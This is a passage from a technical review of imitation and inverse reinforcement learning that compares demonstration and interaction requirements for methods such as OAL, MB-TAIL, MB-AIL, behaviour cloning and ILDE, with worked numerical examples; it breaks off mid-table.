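Shani and colleagues used two versions of the cost, a linear function of the state's features and a neural network. A network's output can change abruptly between similar states, so the training penalised the network unless its output changed at a steady rate as the input changed. They paired each version with two methods for updating the policy: TRPO, which learns only from its newest episodes, and MDPO, which also reuses old ones. Both methods keep each new policy close to the last, as the theory requires.

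Shani and colleagues compared two versions of OAL with Ho and Ermon's GAIL (Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning), which trains a network to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's and uses its output as the cost. They report that both versions outperformed GAIL whether the policy was updated with MDPO or TRPO, although in their introduction they describe the results only as comparable. All three algorithms did significantly better with MDPO than with TRPO. OAL did almost as well with a linear cost as with a neural network cost, which is surprising because Ho and Ermon had regarded a fixed, simple class of costs as the main weakness of apprenticeship learning.

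OAL and GAIL were trained under somewhat different conditions. According to the paper's lists of settings, the neural version of OAL trained with the penalty on abrupt changes and GAIL trained without it. In a separate test on one task, HalfCheetah, the same penalty made GAIL more stable too, though perhaps slower. Some of OAL's advantage over GAIL may therefore come from the penalty. In the two hardest tasks, the TRPO versions of GAIL and of OAL with a neural cost also started from a policy already trained to copy the demonstrations. The linear version of OAL was still competitive without this pretraining.

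These experiments don't test the regret bound. With 10 demonstrations, the bound's demonstration term would be about 45 per episode even in the small example, where an episode can cost at most 10. The good results must come from structure that the theorem ignores, such as similar states calling for similar actions. The learning curves show performance during training only under the simulator's own reward, while the regret is defined by the worst cost in the class.

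The experiments don't test exploration either. The deep version has no optimism bonus and relies on the randomness of its policy to try new actions. That may be enough for learning to walk, where the learner can tell from small variations in its gait how to improve. It would fail on a combination lock unless the demonstrations included the correct sequence of actions.

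## How many demonstrations and interactions are needed

OAL's regret bound has separate terms for interaction and demonstrations because they provide different information. Demonstrations show what the expert does and which states it reaches, which determines what the learner has to match, but they give no information about the actions the expert avoids. The learner can find out where any action leads by interacting with the environment, but this gives it no information about the expert.

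Later methods lowered both requirements. The rates below are for rewards between 0 and 1 per step, so an episode's total reward is at most H, and ε is a loss on that scale. Some papers limit that total to 1 instead. For ten-step episodes, an ε of 0.01 in those papers equals 0.1 here.

### Running a copy of the expert

Xu and colleagues designed MB-TAIL (model-based transition-aware adversarial imitation learning) to remove most of the error that the environment's randomness adds to OAL's visit counts. It assumes an expert that always takes the same action in a given state at a given step. The learner does the following:

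1. Explore without a reward, using the method of Ménard and co-authors, and estimate the transition model.
2. Split the demonstrations into two halves. In every state that the first half contains, copy the expert's action at that step, and act at random elsewhere.
3. Run this copy in the environment and count its visits, up to the point where an episode enters a state that the first half lacks.
4. Take the visit frequencies from that point on from the second half of the demonstrations.
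5. Find the policy whose visitation probabilities under P̂ are closest to the combined estimate.

In the states that the first half covers, the copy acts exactly as the expert would, so its episodes are as good as new demonstrations. The learner can produce any number of them.

Suppose the expert visits a given state at a given step with probability p. All N demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability (1−p)^N, so the chance that they miss it and a new expert episode visits it is p(1−p)^N, which is at most about 0.37/N. Adding this up over S states and H steps gives a bound of order HS/N on the share of expert episodes that enter unseen states.

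With N demonstrations, S states and H steps per episode, up to about HS/N of episodes reach a state that the demonstrations don't cover. A learner that only copies the expert can lose up to H in each of those episodes, so its gap to the expert is of order H²S/N. A learner that counts visits in all the demonstrations has an error of about √(S/N) at each step, or H√(S/N) in total. MB-TAIL counts visits only in the episodes that reach uncovered states, which reduces the error at each step to √(HS/N · S/N) and the total to H^{3/2}S/N. With ten states and ten steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, 1,000 demonstrations give errors of about 1 for copying, 1 for counting visits in all the demonstrations and 0.3 for MB-TAIL. With 10,000 demonstrations, the errors are about 0.1, 0.3 and 0.03.

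The theorem therefore requires Õ(H^{3/2}S/ε) demonstrations and Õ(H³S²A/ε²) episodes of interaction. For ε = 0.1 and two actions, this is about 3,200 demonstrations and 20 million episodes, compared with 100,000 and 200 million for OAL. Nearly all the episodes go into reward-free exploration, and running the copy takes only H²S/ε², or 100,000. Rajaraman et al. proved that a learner needs on the order of H^{3/2}/ε demonstrations even if it knows the transitions, so no algorithm can improve how the number of demonstrations depends on H and ε.

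Xu and colleagues also tested MB-TAIL on Reset Cliff, a small environment known to be hard for imitation, using 100 demonstrations and at most 2,000 episodes. MB-TAIL had a smaller imitation gap than OAL after the same number of episodes, although the theorem gives no guarantee with so little data.

### From states to features

MB-TAIL's bounds grow with the number of states, S. Xu and colleagues replace S with a smaller number of groups of states, but the learner must know the grouping in advance, and all states in a group must have the same rewards, expert action, and probabilities of moving to each group.

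Li, Zhou and Zhang compile rates for other methods, which rely on linear structure. Liu and co-authors (2021) study linear mixture MDPs, where the transition model is an unknown weighted combination of d known functions, and Viano and co-authors (2024) study linear MDPs. OPT-AIL, by Xu and co-authors (2024), works with any class R of candidate rewards and any class Q of candidate action values. It plans optimistically with the action values and does not estimate a transition model.

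| Method | Setting | Demonstrations | Interaction episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAL | S states, deterministic expert | H²S/ε² | H⁴S²A/ε² |
| MB-TAIL | S states, deterministic expert | H^{3/2}S/ε | H³S²A/ε² |
| Liu and co-authors | Linear mixture MDP | H³d²/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² |
| Viano and co-authors | Linear MDP | H²d/ε² | H⁴d³/ε² |
| OPT-AIL | General classes | H²·log\|R\|/ε² | H⁴·d_E·log(\|R\|\|Q\|)/ε² |

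Here d_E measures how hard the class is to explore, and |R| and |Q| are the numbers of functions needed to cover the two classes. With 50 features, 10 steps and 4 actions, the interaction bound for linear MDPs is lower than MB-TAIL's when there are more than about 560 states. The last three methods also allow a stochastic expert. The number of demonstrations they need grows as 1/ε², so halving the error takes four times as many, compared with twice as many for MB-TAIL.

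### Bounds that follow the variance of returns

Li, Zhou and Zhang's algorithm, MB-AIL, keeps a reward and a set of transition models between episodes. A no-regret rule updates the reward to widen the difference in total reward between the average demonstration and the learner's latest episode. The set contains every candidate model whose log-likelihood on the data is within β of the highest. The learner then picks the model and policy that together give the highest total under the current reward, and runs that policy.

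Suppose the learner has tried the treasure path 100 times and succeeded 50 times. If β were 10, every success probability between 0.29 and 0.71 would stay in the set, so the learner would plan as if the path succeeded 71% of the time. After 10,000 tries with the same success rate, the range would be 0.48 to 0.52. The theorem's β is 7·log(K|P|/δ), where K is the number of episodes and |P| is the number of candidate models. For a million episodes and δ = 0.05, β exceeds 110, so the real ranges are much wider.

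On the scale used here, the bounds are

N = Õ( σ_E²·log|R|/ε² + H·log|R|/ε ) demonstrations and

K = Õ( (H² + σ²·d_E·log|P| + σ²·log|R|)/ε² + H·(d_E·log|P| + log|R|)/ε ) episodes.

Here σ_E² is the largest variance of the expert's total reward under any reward in the class, and σ² is the largest variance over all policies the planner might choose. Neither can exceed H²/4. If the total reward of an episode is at most 1, H disappears from both bounds except in logarithms, which is why Li, Zhou and Zhang call them horizon-free.

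The variance enters through Bernstein's inequality, which replaces Hoeffding's. Averaging the total rewards of N demonstrations gives an error of at most √(2σ_E²ℓ/N) + 2Hℓ/(3N), where ℓ is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the number of reward functions divided by the failure probability. With H = 10 steps, ℓ = 10 and a target error of 0.5, the learner needs about 2,260 demonstrations if the expert's total reward has the largest possible standard deviation (5), about 280 if the standard deviation is 1, and 133 if every episode has the same total reward.

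Small variance is a strong condition, because σ_E is set by the worst reward in the class. If the class contains every reward and the expert reaches the treasure half the time, a reward for staying at the treasure makes the total reward vary a lot. The bound on K also depends on policies the expert would never follow. Even with no randomness, its H²/ε² term remains, because the reward player needs that many rounds to settle. In the paper, this term has no factor for the size of the reward class, whereas the matching term in OAL's bound grows with SA.

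The benefit over MB-TAIL depends on the environment's structure. In an environment described only by a list of states, d_E is about SA and log|P| is about S²A, so their product is about S³A², which is SA times the S²A in MB-TAIL's bound.

In experiments with simulated robots, Li, Zhou and Zhang trained seven neural networks to predict the next state. Each network predicted the outcome of the current policy, and the learner trained on the prediction with the highest learned reward, a rough form of optimism. The learner had 64 demonstrations per task, and the results are averages over three random seeds.

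| Task | Expert | Behaviour cloning | GAIL | OPT-AIL | MB-AIL | Steps, OPT-AIL | Steps, MB-AIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,609 | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,439 | 3,451 | 210,000 | 60,000 |
| Walker2d | 4,637 | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,238 | 4,170 | 320,000 | 120,000 |
| Humanoid | 5,885 | 343 | 1,614 | 2,014 | 5,816 | 220,000 | 90,000 |

The last two columns give the number of environment steps each method took to reach its best performance. On Humanoid, OPT-AIL's best was only a third of the expert's reward, so the step counts there are for reaching different levels of performance. MB-AIL still has a large advantage on that task, but the results from three seeds do not show whether it comes from the model, the optimism or tuning.

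Li, Zhou and Zhang also argue that rewards are usually simpler to learn than policies. Halving the width of the reward network hardly changed the result on Walker2d, while cutting the policy network to a quarter of its width reduced the reward from 4,170 to 705. This is weak evidence, because a small policy network may be unable to represent good behaviour however much data it gets.

A test in a 9×9 gridworld is closer to the theory. The learner had one demonstration and a reward that had to be the same within blocks of cells. When each cell had its own reward, learning by interaction did about as well as copying the expert. With larger blocks, it came close to the optimum. The result supports the idea of small reward classes but does not test MB-AIL itself, because this learner used Q-learning with random exploration and rewarded whatever the expert had done.

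### How much interaction is unavoidable

Li, Zhou and Zhang also prove a lower bound on interaction. In their hard example, only the first step matters. The agent picks a string of bits, and the more it agrees with a hidden string, the likelier the agent is to reach a rewarding state instead of a dead end. A learner can discover the hidden string by trying strings and seeing where it lands. It can also watch the expert, which in the version behind this bound picks each bit correctly three times in four. The number of episodes must be at least of order

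σ²·(log|P|)²·e^{−N}/ε².

The factor e^{−N} makes this bound shrink exponentially with the number of demonstrations N. With σ = 5, log|P| = 100 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 2.5 billion episodes without demonstrations and less than one episode with 22 demonstrations. Li, Zhou and Zhang write in the main text that the bound matters while N is much smaller than (log|P|)², which is 10,000 in this example, but they confirm in their appendix that it becomes trivial at a logarithmic number of demonstrations.

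The same theorem requires N to be at least of order σ²/ε², which is 250,000 here. (The printed proof of this part subtracts more than log 2 ≈ 0.69 from 1/2 and so ends in a negative number, but Foster, Block and Misra had proved a bound of the same order for experts that vary their actions.) With that many demonstrations, the theorem no longer requires any interaction. MB-AIL's use of interaction is near-optimal only for a handful of demonstrations, and the theorem does not prove that a successful imitator must interact.

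### Order 1/ε by changing the objective

Dually Regularized AIL (Zhou and colleagues, September 2026) needs on the order of 1/ε demonstrations and 1/ε interactions, even when the expert varies its actions. It adds two penalties to the game between policy and reward. The first, with strength α, grows with the square of the reward, averaged over the places the expert and the learner visit. The second, with strength τ, grows as the policy moves away from a fixed reference policy.

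The squared penalty helps because it makes the reward player's objective curved. Suppose the expert visits some state 0.05 more often than the learner, but the demonstrations suggest 0.05 less often, an error of 0.1. Without a penalty, the reward player chooses between −1 and 1 and picks −1 when 1 was right, so its objective falls short of its maximum by 0.1, the same as the error. With a penalty of r²/2, its best choice equals the estimated difference, so it picks −0.05 instead of 0.05, and the loss is only 0.005, half the square of the error. Sampling errors shrink like 1/√N, so this loss shrinks like 1/N.

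The policy penalty has the same effect on exploration. In OAL, the loss in each episode is proportional to the bonuses along the way, which shrink like 1/√n after n visits. With the penalty, the loss is proportional to the squared bonuses, which shrink like 1/n. Over a million visits, 1/√n sums to about 2,000 and 1/n to about 14, so the regret grows with log K instead of √K.

The reward player uses the same demonstrations in every episode, so its rewards come to depend on the sampling noise in that data. Zhou and colleagues therefore cannot treat the demonstrations as fresh samples in their proof. Instead, they bound the error for all pairs of rewards at once and use half of the curvature to offset it. The other half limits how much the reward can change from one episode to the next.

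For fixed α and τ, the learner needs about H·log|R|/ε demonstrations and about H⁵·d_F·log|F|/(τε) episodes for planning. Here F is the class of action-value functions the learner fits to the data, and d_F is the corresponding measure of how hard F is to explore. F must also contain the result of every planning step, which is a common but demanding assumption.

These numbers bound the gap in the penalised game, and the definitions show how far that can be from the ordinary imitation gap. If the penalised gap is at most ε, the ordinary imitation gap is at most

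ε + αH/2 + τ·D,

where D measures how far the expert is from the reference policy over a whole episode. If the reference policy acts uniformly at random and the expert always takes one action, D is H·log A. With ten steps, two actions and α = τ = 0.1, the two extra terms add about 1.2, however much data the learner has.

Making the extra terms as small as ε requires α of order ε/H and τ of order ε/(H·log A). Because the bounds contain 1/α and 1/τ, the requirements rise back to order H²/ε² demonstrations and H⁶/ε² episodes. A better reference policy reduces these requirements. If it gives the expert's action a probability of 0.9 at every step, D falls from 6.9 to about 1.1. Zhou and colleagues suggest obtaining such a policy by copying the demonstrations. Their result therefore suits a designer who wants the penalties anyway, for example to keep a robot close to a policy that already works.

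### Copying without any interaction

Behaviour cloning ignores the environment and fits a policy to the expert's actions by supervised learning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is behavior cloning all you need?*, showed that the number of demonstrations it needs is also of order 1/ε when the expert is deterministic.

Suppose Π is a finite list of such policies that includes the expert's, and the learner keeps every policy in Π that agrees with all N demonstrations. If a policy would disagree with the expert at least once in a fraction p of the expert's episodes, the learner keeps it with probability (1−p)^N. So with probability at least 1−δ, every remaining policy has p ≤ log(|Π|/δ)/N. The learner and the expert follow the same path until they first disagree, and afterwards the learner can lose at most H, so the gap is at most H·log(|Π|/δ)/N.

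This argument does not depend on how random the environment is. With ten states, ten steps, two actions and δ = 0.05, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 7,200 demonstrations and no interaction. If the expert follows the same policy at every step, the list of possible policies is much shorter and about 1,000 demonstrations are enough. MB-TAIL's bound for the same problem is 3,200 demonstrations and 20 million episodes, so in small environments interaction saves few demonstrations relative to the number of episodes it requires.

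MB-AIL looks even worse in this comparison, needing order 1/ε² demonstrations when the expert is deterministic and the environment random. Li, Zhou and Zhang call this a fundamental difference between the two approaches, because a learner that matches visit frequencies has to estimate them from random episodes. But MB-TAIL also matches visit frequencies and needs only order 1/ε demonstrations, so the difference is not fundamental, at least with a list of states.

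Interaction greatly reduces the number of demonstrations needed when there are few candidate rewards and many candidate policies. With 1,000 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4^10,000 deterministic policies, and the natural logarithm of that number is about 14,000. For 1,000 candidate rewards, the logarithm is about 7. For a gap of 1, behaviour cloning's bound is about 140,000 demonstrations and MB-AIL's is about 240, even at the highest possible variance. But the learner has to explore, and reward-free exploration of an environment this size has a bound of 4 billion episodes. If there is only one candidate reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations.

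### When one demonstration is enough

These worst-case bounds do not explain why methods that interact with the environment often do much better with very few demonstrations. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, trained both kinds of learner on Hopper, a one-legged robot, with episodes of 1,000 steps. With one demonstration, behaviour cloning fell short of the expert's return by 2,543, while a learner that matched the expert's visit frequencies fell short by 33. With ten demonstrations, the shortfalls were 1,397 and 7.

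Their explanation is that falling over is irreversible. In their model, the expert's action keeps the agent among "good" states, and any other action leads to a "bad" state from which it never returns. Suppose there are two steps and two good states, X and Y, which are equally likely at the start and after the expert's action. If both demonstrations start in X, the learner never sees what the expert does in Y at the first step.

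Behaviour cloning has to guess in Y. Half the episodes start there and half of those guesses are wrong, so it loses both steps' rewards in a quarter of the episodes, or 0.5 on average. A learner that matches visit frequencies cannot reduce the mismatch at the first step, since its actions do not affect where it starts. But a wrong action in Y puts it in the bad state at the second step, where the expert never goes. If it acts correctly in Y with probability β, the total mismatch is 2 − β, so it chooses β = 1 and loses no reward.

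For all environments of this kind, Xu and colleagues prove that the matching learner recovers the expert's action everywhere except at the last step, where no later step can reveal a mistake. The learner's gap is at most of order 1, however long the episode, and falls like √(S/N) as the number of demonstrations N grows. In a simulation with 19 good states, one bad state, 1,000 steps and one demonstration, the matching learner lost 0.71 out of 1,000, while behaviour cloning lost 999. The error in the estimated visit frequencies was 1,895, so a bound based on that error would have been useless.

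The simulation exaggerates the difference. Behaviour cloning estimated a separate policy for every step, so it learned nothing at step 6 from seeing the same state at step 5. The expert's best action in each state was the same at every step, and a single demonstration of 1,000 steps passes through each of the 19 good states about 50 times. Behaviour cloning that pooled its data over steps would have seen the right action in every state. The Hopper result does not have this weakness, because a robot's positions hardly ever repeat exactly.

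The proofs also assume that the learner knows the transitions. Xu and colleagues expect the results to hold for a learner that accurately estimates its own visit frequencies by running its policy, but they do not prove this. Interaction helps because the demonstrations contain no falls, so only the learner's own attempts can show which actions cause them.

Without such irreversible mistakes, matching can do worse than copying, as in the earlier example of paths A and B. Xu and colleagues also study environments where the agent stays in its starting state whatever it does. A wrong action there does not affect later states, so nothing at later steps corrects it. They prove that the matching learner's gap can be of order H√(S/N), which grows in proportion to the episode length H.

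## Whether expert data can replace exploration

A demonstration records which state followed each of the expert's actions, so it contains data about the environment as well as the expert. These data cover only the states and actions in the expert's trajectories, and researchers disagree about whether an imitator has to explore beyond them.

### Trying only what looks best

Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a learner with enough demonstrations never has to explore on purpose. Their motive was safety, because earlier algorithms explore until they have an accurate model of every state they can reach, and for a helicopter those states include crashes. Their own helicopter first crashed while a human pilot was exploring. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the rotor head broke apart in mid-air.

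Their learner knows the true reward and lacks only the transition model, so it has an easier problem than inverse reinforcement learning. It proceeds as follows:

1. Record N episodes of the teacher and average their total rewards.
2. Estimate the transition model from all the data so far.
3. Compute a policy that is nearly optimal in this model.
4. Run the policy for a number of test episodes and average their total rewards.
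5. Stop if this average is at most ε/2 below the teacher's. Otherwise add the test episodes to the data and return to step 2.

Suppose the carrot is worth 5.5 and the treasure path is worth 5 on average, but the model values the path at 7. The learner takes the path and collects data that correct the model. If the path is really worth 8 and the model values it at 3, the learner takes the carrot and never discovers the error. Acting on the model therefore corrects overestimates but not underestimates. An underestimate can make the learner do worse than the teacher only if it concerns the teacher's own route, and the demonstrations prevent underestimates there.

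In the proof, whenever a policy fails the test, the model has overestimated its value by at least ε/8. With rewards between 0 and 1, the policy must then take a badly modelled action with probability at least ε/(16H). Each time it does, the model improves, which limits the number of rounds to order 1/ε³. Each round needs order 1/ε² test episodes, so the total is of order 1/ε⁵ episodes.

The number of demonstrations is of order 1/ε³. The learner can ignore actions that the teacher takes so rarely that their combined effect is less than ε. The rarest actions it can't ignore have a probability proportional to ε, and the learner needs about 1/ε² examples of each.

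The theorem's constants are so large that with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 0.05, it requires about 17 trillion demonstrations. Imitating a deterministic expert in the same environment requires about 720 demonstrations and no interaction. So in small environments, the theorem applies only when there are far more demonstrations than imitation requires.

Unlike a learner that only copies the expert, one that knows the reward can learn a good policy from poor demonstrations. The proof only requires the model to be accurate along one good policy, so the demonstrations are enough if they pass through the states that policy visits. The theorem also covers continuous systems such as a helicopter, provided the next state is linear in known features of the current state and in the control inputs, plus noise. For these systems, the requirements grow polynomially with the dimension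 of the state.

Relying on the teacher can also be inefficient. *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison, compares two cases. In the first, one demonstration reveals the only setting that opens a 20-bit lock, which a learner on its own may need a million tries to find. In the second, an ordinary environment with few states, a learner that never explores may need a number of demonstrations proportional to SA, the number of states times the number of actions, although it could have learned everything by itself.

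Their learner, which also observes rewards, explores to learn whatever it can learn efficiently that way and relies on the teacher for the rest. Before each episode, it reports the return it expects from its own policy. The teacher demonstrates only if that return is too far below the teacher's own. An overconfident learner gets no demonstration because it will learn from its failures. In a simulated blocks world, the learner needed demonstrations only to find out when an action is possible (for example, it can't put down a block it isn't holding). It learned how often each action succeeds by trying the actions itself.

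### When demonstrations are scarce

Shani and colleagues agree that unlimited demonstrations would make exploration unnecessary, but they object that with few demonstrations, the model can be wrong even in states the expert visits. They also point out that 1/ε⁵ episodes correspond to a regret of order K^{4/5} over K episodes, compared with √K for their algorithm, OAL. Over a million episodes, ignoring all other factors, those regrets are about 63,000 and 1,000.

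Shani and colleagues tested whether expert data can replace exploration on a 32-step chain with two states. In the good state, one action usually keeps the learner there but has a fixed probability of moving it to the bad state, and the other action always moves it there. The learner cannot leave the bad state. The expert always tries to stay in the good state. They ran OAL for 10,000 episodes with and without its optimism bonuses, using several different numbers of demonstrations and averaging each result over 400 random seeds. Regret was consistently lower with the bonuses.

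The bonuses still helped when the learner's transition model started with the demonstration data, but the size of the benefit depended on the slip probability. If the expert slips 1% of the time, about 73 of 100 demonstrations are still in the good state at the last step, compared with about four if it slips 10% of the time. When slips were rare, starting from the demonstrations lowered the regret almost as much as the bonuses did, and combining the two lowered it most. When slips were common, the demonstrations contained too little data about the later steps to help much.

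The test shows that a limited set of demonstrations can leave gaps on the expert's own route, and that deliberately looking for those gaps fills them faster. It does not settle whether expert data can replace exploration in general, because it compares two versions of OAL, neither of which is Abbeel and Ng's procedure, in a variant of a standard hard exploration problem.

In a second test, each episode starts in one of 50 states at random, and the expert always moves to the same next state. After 50 demonstrations, a policy that only copies the expert has typically not seen 36% of the starting states and acts at random in them. OAL can still find the right action in those states by matching where the expert goes next. Shani and colleagues started OAL from the copied policy, and its regret was much lower than with copying alone when there were few demonstrations. Once the demonstrations covered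 most starting states, the two did about equally well.

### Pretraining the policy and the reward

Several experiments that started from a policy copied from expert data, to save interaction, found that the policy got worse as soon as training against a learned reward began. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*. Their bound on the imitation gap after K updates has one term for the error of the initial policy, which copying reduces, and another for the initial reward's error in comparing that policy with the expert. If the reward starts out random, the second term can be large however good the initial policy is.

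Their method, CoPT-AIL, gets an initial reward from the same copied policy. It uses the logarithm of the probability that the copy assigns to each action. This works for an expert that takes better actions more often, according to π^E_h(a|s) = exp(Q_h(s,a) − V_h(s)), where Q and V also credit the expert for keeping its choices varied. Taking the logarithm and inserting the equation for Q gives

log π^E_h(a|s) = r_h(s,a) − V_h(s) + Σ_{s'} P(s'|s,a) V_{h+1}(s').

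The V terms cancel when added up over an episode, because each step adds the value that the next step subtracts. Only the value of the starting state remains, and it is the same for every policy. Using the log-probability as the reward therefore gives the same difference in return between any two policies as the true reward does. If the expert takes the carrot path 90% of the time and the treasure path 10%, the two paths get rewards of −0.1 and −2.3. The difference of 2.2 already includes everything that happens after the choice.

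The learner can compute this reward without knowing the transition model, but the reward depends on the old environment. For example, if somebody repairs the treasure path, the penalty of 2.3 stays. The reward is therefore a good starting point for imitation but a poor substitute for the expert's reward in other environments.

With N demonstrations, the theorem bounds the imitation gap, up to constants and logarithms, by

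C·SAH²/(KN) + √(SAH²/N) + √(SAH⁴/(KN)).

C is the largest ratio, over all states, of how often the copy visits a state to how often the expert does. If the copy falls over in 1% of episodes and the expert in 0.01%, C is at least 100. The table compares this bound with the paper's bound for training without pretraining, using 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, 10,000 demonstrations and C = 100.

| Updates K | Terms that shrink with K, no pretraining | Terms that shrink with K, CoPT-AIL | Demonstration term, no pretraining | Demonstration term, CoPT-AIL |
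|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 0.16 | 1.4 | 0.45 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.005 | 1.4 | 0.45 |

The demonstration term is lower because of the step-by-step error bound, which also applies to OAL, not because of pretraining. The gain from pretraining is in the terms that shrink with K, and it is largest early in training.

The theorem does not show whether pretraining can replace exploration, because it assumes that the learner computes the values of its policies exactly. Neither bound therefore has a term for learning the transitions. In OAL's regret bound, that term is 1.4 per episode after a million episodes, ten times the 0.14 in the table.

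In experiments on eight simulated control tasks with three seeds each, pretraining only the policy left learning speed about the same and made training unstable on some tasks. Pretraining both was faster and more stable. Shani and colleagues had found that pretraining the policy alone sped up OAL and GAIL on a robot task, so the effect of policy pretraining seems to depend on the algorithm and the task.

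### Starting from the expert's states

A learner can also use demonstrations to choose where its episodes begin. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) do this in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*, so that imitation algorithms don't have to relearn, for every reward they try, how to reach the important states that the expert has already reached.

If the expert walks to the end of the 20-step chain on which random exploration fails, a learner that can start from any state in the demonstration can learn to walk the whole chain in 40 short episodes. It begins at the last state, tries both actions and keeps the better one. Then it starts one state earlier, tries both actions there, and continues with what it has already learned. It repeats this until it reaches the start of the chain, after 20 stages.

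On this chain, a learner that remembers its attempts needs at most 20 episodes even from the normal start, so the saving is only relative to random exploration. Swamy and colleagues instead use a tree for their theorem, where each sequence of actions leads to a different leaf and only one of the A^H leaves has a reward. Even a careful explorer has to search the leaves. They prove that the standard algorithms need on the order of A^H interactions on this tree to come within half of the best return.

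Their algorithm MMDP (Moment Matching by Dynamic Programming) works backwards, as in the chain example. For each step h, it starts episodes in states that the expert visited at step h, takes one random action, and follows the policies it has already learned for the later steps. It then picks the policy for step h whose total reward is closest to the expert's under the worst reward in the class R. Each stage takes about

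H³A²·log(|Π||R|/δ)/ε² interactions,

where Π is the class of policies. A second algorithm, NRMM, starts at a randomly chosen step each time and learns one policy for all steps.

The saving appears only for long episodes. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.5 requires ε to be about 0.5/H², because errors can grow with the square of the episode length H. In the tree with two actions and 50 steps, the bound for all stages together is then about 5 × 10¹⁶ interactions, ignoring constants, which is more than the 10¹⁵ leaves. With 100 steps, it is 2 × 10¹⁹ interactions, compared with 10³⁰ leaves. The tree is also easy to solve by imitation, because a single demonstration shows the whole path. The lower bound applies to algorithms that search for each reward from scratch.

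MMDP can do better than copying the expert because it accounts for the effects of its own later mistakes. Suppose the learner has to stay in the top two of three rows, the expert always stays in the middle one, and the learner's policy for the second step slips down a row 5% of the time. A learner that copies the expert goes straight at the first step and loses about 5 on average over 100 steps. MMDP chooses the first step with the faulty second step in place, so it moves up first, which makes the slip harmless, and loses nothing.

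Starting from the expert's states has two drawbacks:

- **Access.** Somebody must be able to put the environment into a chosen state. Many simulators allow this, but a real robot usually doesn't, and forward interaction rules it out. In a deterministic environment, the learner can get the same effect by replaying the expert's actions up to that point.
- **Compounding errors.** Suppose that a policy makes a fatal mistake in the very first state 5% of the time and loses all 100 steps' reward, which costs it 5 per episode. If training starts equally often at each of the 100 steps, only one start in 100 can reveal the mistake. The average training error is 0.0005, compared with 0.05 if every training episode begins at the real start. A learner that stops at an error of 0.001 would accept this policy.

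Swamy and colleagues therefore also mix the two kinds of start in an algorithm called FILTER. They could not prove that the mixture keeps both kinds of error small. On four of five tasks in their experiments, FILTER learned good policies significantly faster than the same method without expert starts. For the walking robots, starting from expert states half the time worked better than always doing so. In large mazes, where exploration is harder, always starting from expert states worked best.

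### Why testing rewards needs more exploration

CATY-IRL tests candidate rewards and does not use the demonstrations while it explores. Lazzati and colleagues proved that no algorithm can test rewards with substantially fewer episodes. Expert data can still reduce the episodes needed for imitation, which is a different task.

To test a reward, the learner has to know the best return any policy could achieve under it. That return may depend on how often the treasure path succeeds, even if the expert never takes that path. An imitator doesn't need to know the best return, because by taking the carrot path like the expert, it earns the same return as the expert under every possible reward.

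Swamy and colleagues proved that a learner can start from the expert's states, because in each round it only needs a policy as good as the expert's. In an earlier draft, they had wrongly concluded that algorithms that look for the best policy in every round could not do this. Starting from the expert's states only helps a learner compete with policies that visit similar states, so it may miss the best policy for a reward that the algorithm has made up. As in the proof for OAL, if the learner does as well as the expert under each round's reward, its total shortfall under any one reward is at most the reward player's regret. The average shortfall per round goes to zero, even if the learner never finds the best policy for any reward.

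The exponential lower bound is also consistent with the polynomial bounds for reward-free exploration, because those are polynomial in the number of states S, and the tree with 50 steps has about 2 × 10¹⁵ states.

A learner that only imitates the expert still has to learn about the states near the expert's route and how to return to it after a mistake. It doesn't need to explore the rest of the environment, but a learner that must evaluate every possible reward function does.

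### Exploring to outperform the expert

Staying near the expert is a poor strategy if the expert is mediocre. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations*, add two kinds of exploration to imitation in a method called ILDE (Imitation Learning with Double Exploration). One is an optimism bonus. The other is a curiosity reward for leaving the demonstrated routes. Before training, ILDE fits a model of the environment to the demonstrations alone, and the learner then earns more wherever this model predicts the next state badly. The goal is the policy that minimises

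max over r of ( V^E(r) − V^π(r) ) − λ·(expected prediction error along π),

where λ sets the weight of curiosity.

Unlike the optimism bonus, the curiosity reward does not fade, because the model is never trained on new data. If all demonstrations lead to the carrot, the model predicts the treasure path badly, and the learner earns extra reward there no matter how often it goes. This helps if the expert overlooked the treasure but does harm if the expert had a good reason to stay away. A helicopter, for example, could earn extra reward for crashing, since a crash would also be novel.

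The theory covers this modified objective, not the true reward. Over K episodes, the regret is of order K^{2/3}, plus a term proportional to K that accounts for error in the demonstrations. The analysis applies to a version of ILDE that requires too much computation to run at scale, and the experiments use a simpler one.

In those experiments, the learner saw only a tenth of the expert's play before the expert lost its first life in each of six Atari games. The table gives the scores relative to the expert's, averaged over the games.

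| Method | Average score (expert = 1) | Games in which it beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation reward only | 0.37 | 1 |
| ILDE without curiosity | 0.64 | 2 |
| ILDE without uncertainty bonus | 3.50 | 4 |
| ILDE without imitation reward | 4.71 | 5 |
| Curiosity only | 4.87 | 5 |
| ILDE | 5.33 | 6 |

Most of the gain comes from curiosity, and the imitation reward adds little. The results also vary a lot between runs. In StarGunner, ILDE averaged 25,361 points over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 38,557, against the expert's 22,495.

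Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that ILDE depends on tasks in which seeking novelty also earns reward. That condition is plausible for many Atari games, where progress brings new scenes. On four simulated robot tasks, ILDE's advantage over curiosity alone was much smaller. On Walker2d, for example, the two methods scored 998 and 997.

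## Choosing what the expert demonstrates

In AceIRL and RLE, the learner chooses where to go, and the expert answers in whatever states the learner reaches. A learner can also choose what to ask the expert to demonstrate, which matters when an hour of a person's time costs more than a million simulated episodes.

### Three kinds of request

The smallest request a learner can make is for an action label. The expert either names its action in a single state, as in the work of Lindner and colleagues, or says whether it would ever take a given action, which RLE also allows. A learner can also request a whole demonstration from a state it chooses, or a demonstration in an environment whose transition model it chooses, for example by moving a wall.

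| Request | What the answer contains | What the request requires |
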